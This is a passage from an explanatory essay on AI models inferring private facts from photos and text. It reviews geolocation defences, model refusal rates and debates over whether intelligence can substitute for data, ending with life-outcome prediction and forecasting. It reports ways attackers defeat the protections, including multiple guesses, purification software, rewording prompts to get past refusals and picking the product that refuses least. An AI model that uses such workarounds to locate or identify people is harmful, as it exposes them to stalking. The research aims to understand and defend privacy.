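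Compressing or resizing the edited photos barely changed the results. The team also tested attackers who knew about the defence. The most successful asked for three guesses instead of one, and at least one of GPT-5-mini's guesses was within 25 km for 27% of the photos. Allowing three guesses is a more lenient standard, but a stalker could easily check three places. Telling the model to ignore clues that conflicted with the rest of the scene helped attackers less.

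GeoShift may work less well against stronger models, because they might notice its edits more often. In 65% of the cases where it failed, the attacking model noticed that an edited clue didn't fit and rejected it. Someone comparing several photos of the same place might also notice the edits if GeoShift had made the photos point to different cities.

The protection costs about six cents and takes about 36 seconds per photo, but the bigger drawback is that it makes the picture inaccurate. Software measured the edited photos as very similar to the originals, yet a friend of the photographer would see a ship with the wrong name. This may be acceptable in a holiday photo, but not in a news photo or an insurance claim.

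### Changing pixels that people don't notice

Other researchers try to mislead models without changing what people see. An *adversarial perturbation* is a pattern of small pixel changes calculated to make a neural network misread an image. The calculation requires access to the network's internals, which companies keep private, so researchers calculate the changes on open models and hope they also work on commercial ones.

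To make a photo's location harder for AI models to infer, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, slightly altered its pixels. They had a model describe the photo without any geographical detail, then subtracted the numerical representation of that description from that of the photo. This left a rough estimate of the photo's geographical content. They then calculated pixel changes that weakened this part of the representation while preserving the rest, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 levels. The share of street views that GPT-4o located within 1 km fell from 7.3% to 1.1%. For Gemini 2.5, it fell only from 8.7% to 4.7%. The protection still worked after compression and blurring, but the main tests didn't include an attacker who tries to remove it.

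A year later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested GeoShield against a method of their own. Theirs uses an image generator to rebuild the photo in small steps, nudging each step so that an open geolocation model will match the picture with a false location. This table gives the share of photos located within 1 km, using Luo and colleagues' Californian photos that show both a home and a person:

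| Model | Unprotected | GeoShield | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 14.9% | 3.0% |

GeoShield gave little protection against Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after it. The newer model can't be the whole explanation, because GeoShield also did worse in the later team's test of GPT-4.1, which both teams tested on street views. GeoShield cut the share of images that GPT-4.1 located within 25 km from 23% to 4% in the original test, but only from 24% to 16% in the later one. The difference may come from image size or other details of the setup, and the later team had a rival method to promote. Whatever the cause, users can't count on getting the protection reported in the original paper.

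The newer method mainly hides which street a photo was taken on. These four models still located 33% to 46% of the protected photos to within 25 km of the true location, and GPT-5 placed nearly all of them within 750 km. For stronger protection, the team's software replaces houses and plants in the photo, but people can see the changes.

Three expert raters gave the subtly altered photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the original. Resizing and compression didn't weaken the protection overall. But an attacker can run a photo through software that removes adversarial changes. In a small test, this reduced GPT-5's average location error from 194 km to 50 km, compared with 20 km for unprotected photos. Wang, Li and colleagues report that the protection also held against an agent with search and zoom, and against attackers who combined several photos or models.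 Protecting each photo takes about two minutes on a powerful graphics card.

All these photo defences have the same weakness as reworded text. Once someone has posted a photo, they can't update its protection, while an attacker can save it and wait for a better model. Defences that add noise to statistics or padding to network traffic can at least be strengthened for future releases.

### Refusing to answer

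Companies can also train their models to decline these requests, but refusals are rare in authorship attribution. Of the models Desai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but for under 2% of texts through the API. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments in Claude Code but for only 14 of the same comments through the API, so an attacker can choose the product where the model refuses least.

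Models are more likely to refuse requests to locate a photo. In tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 complied with only 29% of direct requests for coordinates, though it complied more often when asked for an address. Claude and GPT-5 still described visual clues to the location in over 94% of their refusals, withholding only the final answer. The team also found that attackers can get around these refusals by changing the prompt.

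Refusing every request to locate a photo would also fail the many people who have good reasons to ask. A tourist, for example, may want to know the name of a monument, and naming it exposes nobody. A better rule would let the precision of the answer depend on what the photo shows.

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on photos that people had labelled with the right level of location detail to disclose: no more than a broad region, a country or city, or an exact place. The unmodified models' answers matched the label only 28% to 47% of the time. A simple classifier that read the models' internal state before they answered was right 54% to 59% of the time. The models therefore contained information about how sensitive a photo was, but their answers often didn't reflect it.

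The team's method uses that internal state to predict the right level, then adjusts the model's internal numbers as it writes, to make the answer vaguer or more precise. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B:

| Method | Right level | Too precise | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Written privacy policy in the prompt | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Same push towards vagueness for every photo | 50.0% | 34.7% | 15.3% |
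| Adjusting to each photo | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Extra training on good answers | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

Extra training prevented the most leaks but made more than a fifth of the answers too vague to be useful. Adjusting to each photo kept more answers useful but still revealed too much in nearly a third of cases. Written instructions were unreliable. On a model from Meta, they cut the share of overly precise answers from 41% to 24% but raised the share of overly vague ones from 21% to 41%.

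The method only modestly changed results on tests of general ability. Because its target depends on what the photo shows, an attacker should have less room to get a precise answer by rewording the request. But the internal state it reads also depends on the question, so wording could still affect the result. A company can enforce such a limit only on models it runs itself, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the adjustment out.

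## Do these cases show that intelligence can replace data?

People often misjudge what a comment or photo gives away, and some writers have drawn a much larger conclusion from this. Their argument has four steps:

1. People thought that certain inferences were impossible from the data available.
2. A model made them anyway.
3. So people are poor judges of how much limited data allows.
4. So a far more capable system may need far less observation than people assume.

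### Helicopters and starships

Scott Alexander began his Astral Codex Ten post with predictions that a superintelligence could escape a sealed data centre or build nanomachines from simple components. Sceptics call such feats physically impossible. Believers answer that a chimp in a tree feels safe because it can't imagine arrows, ladders or helicopters. Sceptics reply that people, unlike chimps, can imagine things they can't yet build, such as starships. They argue that a smarter mind might build the starship but would do little that nobody had thought of.

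Alexander wrote that watching o3 locate photos was the first time he felt he had real evidence on this question, and it put him in the chimp's position. He was calmer by the end of the post, because o3 seemed to use cues that people understand, such as plants, rock and the colour of the sky, and it failed when a picture contained too little information. But he wondered whether people dismiss any feat as "simple pattern-matching" once they are used to it.

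The analogy fits the argument only loosely. The chimp fails to imagine a method, while the people amazed by o3 had underestimated how much information a photo contains. Using a helicopter also doesn't remove the need for data, because the pilot still has to know which tree the chimp is in.

In *OpenAI o3's GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI*, Alberto Romero (2025) also drew a strong conclusion, relying on Gwern's maxim that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence." A model that answers wrongly may still have the knowledge and only need a better prompt. Romero's example was Piper's long prompt, because he thought o3 played much worse without it. In the later test on 200 images, the prompt gave no benefit, so the example fails. The maxim also applies only to knowledge the model already has. If a lawn in Michigan looks just like one in Oregon,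 no prompt will help a model tell them apart.

Daniel Kang rejected the conclusion in a comment that Astral Codex Ten reprinted. He argued that researchers had known since about 2016, when the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, that a system with enough examples can decisively beat human players. Depending on the task, "enough" could mean 10,000 examples or billions.

### What the surprise is evidence of

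These cases became famous because the models succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed about a fifth of Luo and colleagues' private photos within 564 metres of their true locations. At that rate, if 1,000 people each tried a similar photo and only the impressed ones posted their results, the public would see about 200 successes and none of the 800 failures.

Still, one genuine success disproves a claim that something is impossible. o3 gave a margin of 8 km for its guess in Nepal, and a random point on land would fall that close to the right spot about once in 740,000 tries. Chance therefore can't explain the guess, although the popularity of the trek to Everest could explain much of it.

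Another possibility is that laypeople are surprised because they don't know what experts can do. Alexander considered this after seeing Sam Patterson narrowly lose to o3, especially since a few other people beat o3's score on the same images. He doubted that any human could have located Piper's beach or his own rocks, but nobody had tested this. When readers pointed him to Trevor Rainbolt's feats, he argued that if people didn't even know a human could locate a picture of blue sky, a superintelligence would surprise them even more.

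That reply supports the claim that laypeople are poor judges, but a layperson can correct the mistake by asking an expert such as Rainbolt. The argument extends to systems more capable than any human only if the experts are wrong too. In most of the cases involving text, they weren't. Lermen and colleagues, for example, mainly reduced the cost of work that a skilled investigator could already do.

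The prediction of race from X-rays is the best counterexample, because neural networks could do it while radiologists barely beat chance. An expert's failure to see a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the pattern isn't there. But the networks were specialized and had been trained on large sets of X-rays labelled by race, and part of the signal probably came from how hospitals took the images. Training on this data revealed a pattern that intelligent people had missed, which is almost the opposite of intelligence replacing data.

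People can also overestimate or underestimate how much a cue reveals. Alexander expected o3 to locate his old house more easily than a bare plain, but the house was harder. In the survey by Wang, Taft and colleagues, people sometimes suspected traits that a comment didn't reveal. Unreliable judgement is a reason to be less certain about how much data a task needs, but it doesn't show that the task needs less data than people think.

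### Old observations in place of new ones

Each of these systems combined a small cue with a vast number of earlier observations of the same world, and performed worse where those observations were lacking. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 named none of the peer reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar. More reasoning helped it most with writers it knew slightly, so intelligence contributed mainly by making better use of what the model had already learned.

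Defenders of the argument can reply that this distinction often makes no practical difference. A capable system would act in a world of cities, companies, software and people that its training data describes at length, so it may need very few new observations to answer questions about that world. Someone who mentions a hook turn has still revealed where they live, even though the model learned about hook turns years earlier.

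Some go further and expect AI systems to learn more from the same amount of data. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, while developers of self-driving cars needed decades. The group, which expects very rapid AI progress, sees no reason why learning efficiency should be limited to the human level. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent years watching roads, objects and people. But language models have read far more text than any human could, so people still show that a mind can learn many things from much less data than current models use.

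The post was a reply to Arvind Narayanan, who co-developed the Netflix attack, and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society slowly. They think new scientific and social knowledge will probably require experiments on people or organizations, from drug trials to economic policy, and that the burden on society limits how fast anyone can run them. AI Futures Project answers that some people have advanced social science mostly by reading history and talking to others, and that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. That may be a good reason to expect fast learning, but those conversations are a huge supply of new observations, so the example doesn't show that a system could manage without them.

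### Thousands of facts about each family

If intelligence could easily make up for missing observations, skilled researchers with rich data should be able to predict a good deal about people's lives. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this in 2017, using data from a study that had surveyed the families of children born in large American cities around 2000, at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

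The organizers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether it was short of money. The teams also received the true outcomes for half the families, which made the task easier than a real forecast. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

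The score was R², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 on grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. A simple regression did only slightly worse with four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

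Whether such a score seems impressive depends on what people expected. In Kosinski's controlled study of faces, predictions also accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's politics, which was surprising because the model had only a photo. The same 5% was disappointing in the Challenge because the teams had thousands of facts about each family.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the organizers had just picked six difficult questions. Using data from the same study, they trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Complex models typically improved R² by only 0.01 over a regression on a single variable.

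Some outcomes were much easier to predict:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents are married to each other | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

These outcomes change slowly or follow a regular path. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the best complex model. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar effect in scientists' careers. It calls the predictability of the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers, largely illusory. The index builds on its own past values, so a model can predict it well without detecting who will do good work.

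### Missing facts or poor methods?

The low scores alone don't show whether the data lacked the necessary information or the methods failed to extract it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, separate the two with a standard formula:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose recorded data are identical. No method can remove it without new or better data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people with those data, so a better method can reduce it. Intelligence could therefore replace data only by reducing learning error.

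To find out what the data had missed, the team interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades the Challenge's best model had predicted badly. It had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He was attending school online, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he played video games during lessons. The last survey used for the predictions had been done years earlier. A girl called Hennessey scored 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. At age 9 she had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option on the form, but that answer couldn't show that the two fought physically.

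These explanations came after the fact, and other children may have done well despite similar trouble. But the explanations do show that a record with thousands of entries can lack important facts. A model can't deduce from a survey of a boy at age 9 that he will take his lessons in the basement at 15.

Learning error was probably large too. The teams had only 2,121 families to learn from, while a model that considers each variable and every pair has 500,500 numbers to estimate, even with just 1,000 of the variables. Lundberg and colleagues didn't measure how much of the error was irreducible, so a better method might still improve the scores considerably. Most of the models in the Challenge also lacked the general knowledge of the world that a language model uses when it reads a Reddit comment. Cantrell and colleagues left out newer methods, including models pretrained on many other tables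 of data, and say it is an open question how well these would do.

Salganik and colleagues found that the predictions in the 160 entries were much closer to one another than to the truth, and that nearly every team had trouble predicting the same families' outcomes. We would expect this if the data lacked the deciding facts, although methods that learn from the same small sample can also share mistakes.

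### Is forecasting near its limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor extended this idea to world events. They argued that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people already perform close to that limit. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters, particularly teams of them, on geopolitical events such as elections.

AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but does not accept that they lie at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought that professional pundits forecast as well as anyone could. Researchers then identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, and later found better ways to combine many people's predictions. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, because people may be closer to the limit there than in most fields.

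AI systems have since matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human predictions date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

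A direct contest avoids that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On a scale where 0 is a tie, the bots' score relative to the professionals rose from −20.0 in spring 2025 to −1.25 a year later and −0.26 in summer 2026. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what actually happened, while at −0.26 the difference is negligible. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

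A tie doesn't settle the dispute, because AI systems should level off at about this point if people are already near the limit and soon pull ahead if they aren't. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander put the odds at about 70 to 30 that the systems will end up far ahead. He was answering Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Alexander objected that leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes results hard to predict, but Reeves and his colleagues had checked mismatched games and found that the markets' lead was still small.

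Even Alexander expected only modest gains. He imagined a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. Using three rough analogies, including one to chess programs' lead over people, he estimated that the best possible AI would on average give the event a 54%, 56% or 62% chance. Predicting it with certainty would add one bit of information, while these improvements would add between 0.1 and 0.3 of a bit. He called this napkin maths, but the estimates imply a much smaller advantage than his chimp analogy suggests.

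### Which questions resemble the successes?

The successful inferences mostly concern facts that were already fixed and had left many related traces. A street's location affects its plants, road markings, buildings and signs, so a model can miss several of these clues and still identify the region. The answers could usually be checked, which helps developers train models on similar questions and lets researchers count mistakes.

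| Question | Already fixed? | Available traces | When can someone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did someone take this street photo? | Yes | Many | Now, if the photographer knows |
| Who wrote this review? | Yes | Many, if the writer has published | Now, if records exist |
| How tall will this nine-year-old be at 15? | Partly | Few but strong | In six years |
| What grades will the child get at 15? | No | Many but weak | In six years |
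| Does this untested drug work? | Yes | Often few | After a trial |

How well a model can answer a question depends more on whether present evidence determines the answer than on whether the question is about the past or the future. A nine-year-old's height at 15 is in the future, but their current height is a good guide to it. o3 couldn't work out where a close-up of a lawn was taken, even though the location was already fixed. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions about people's lives to work best over very short periods, or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide.

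Politics is also hard to predict because the people involved respond to predictions and to one another. Lawfare observes that carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but governments adjust to each other's moves. A forecast that a country will attack may lead its neighbour to prepare, and the attack may then not happen.

Sometimes the simplest way to make a question easier to answer is to ask someone. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues that tried to predict births and adoptions. A small survey gave better predictions than government records on far more people, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.
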